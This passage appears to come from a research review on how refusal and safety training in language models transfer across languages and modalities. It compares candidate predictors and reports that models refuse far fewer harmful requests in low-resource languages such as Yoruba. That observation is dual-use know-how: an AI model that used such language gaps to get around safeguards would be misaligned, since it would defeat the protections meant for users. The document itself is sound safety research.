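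The best predictor of transfer depended on the task. Similar sentence structure mattered most for identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations. The number of three-letter sequences the two languages shared was the best predictor for sorting sentences by topic with a simple model that counted letter sequences. Refusal depends on meaning more than on grammar or spelling, so these results don't clearly show which measure of relatedness would predict its transfer.

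Accuracy also depended on which languages were in the pretraining data. When the topic classifier used representations from a multilingual model, its average accuracy was 68.3% if that model's pretraining had included both the training and test languages, 46.5% if it had included only the test language, 36.1% if only the training language, and 33.2% if neither. A language may therefore benefit more from having enough text in pretraining than from having a close relative in the safety data.

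Safety experiments give mixed evidence on whether protection transfers better between related languages. In the Qwen3-VL study, safety neurons found in German reduced attack success in French and Spanish more than neurons found in Chinese did. But Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training in English protected Latvian better than training in Lithuanian, its closest relative in their test.

A model must be competent in a language to refuse usefully in it, but competence isn't enough. In the Nigerian study, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both understood most of the Yoruba requests, but only Gemini often refused them.

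### Comparing the predictors

The table compares the candidate properties. "Intervention" means researchers changed the property, or the part of the model it describes, and measured the effect on the model's behaviour.

| Property | Tested across languages | Tested across modalities | Evidence | Known counterexample or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | Yes, for toxicity | Not for safety | Correlation | LLaVA matches images with captions, but a LLaVA model refused almost no harmful requests with images |
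| Parallel refusal directions | Yes | Yes, for speech and images | Intervention | The English direction affects refusal in Yoruba, but models answer most harmful Yoruba requests |
| Safety-neuron overlap | Yes | Yes, for images | Correlation and intervention | Qwen3-VL is safer in Chinese than in French or German, despite low overlap |
| Separation of harmful and harmless requests | Yes | Yes, for speech | Correlation and intervention | Llama separates them better in Yoruba than in German, but refuses less often in Yoruba |
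| Language relatedness | Yes | Does not apply | Comparison of training languages | English training protects Latvian better than Lithuanian training |
| General competence | Yes | Not for safety | Correlation | GPT-4o mini understands most Yoruba requests but refuses almost none |
| Divergence between activations | No | Yes, for speech | Theory and a few measurements | Divergences of 0.22 and 3.33 went with similar differences |
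| Gradient agreement | No | No | Theory | It is the same in both directions, but English and Latvian transfer unequally |

Each property captures only part of what a refusal requires. Retrieval accuracy correlated with transfer at *r* = 0.73 in the toxicity experiment, but it measures whether a model represents a sentence's meaning similarly in two languages, which a model may do without recognising harm. Parallel directions show that two channels can use the same refusal mechanism, but not that requests in both channels activate it.

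Projecting a request's representation onto the English refusal direction comes closer to measuring that activation. Aziz and colleagues found lower projections in low-resource languages, where models also refused less often. For images and speech, developers would first have to subtract the shift that all inputs in the channel share. Even then, a higher-than-usual projection does not guarantee a refusal, because an image can change how often a model refuses without changing the text refusal signal.

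The correlations are also hard to interpret because the properties tend to occur together. Languages with more pretraining text usually have higher competence, better retrieval accuracy and more overlap with English, and developers are more likely to have given them direct safety training. Data from 10 or 17 languages are not enough to separate these causes statistically. Experiments could separate them by changing one property at a time, as Yang and colleagues did when they moved the same classifier from layer to layer. A similar experiment could add pretraining text in one low-resource language, leave the English safety training unchanged, and measure which of these properties improved along with the refusal rate.
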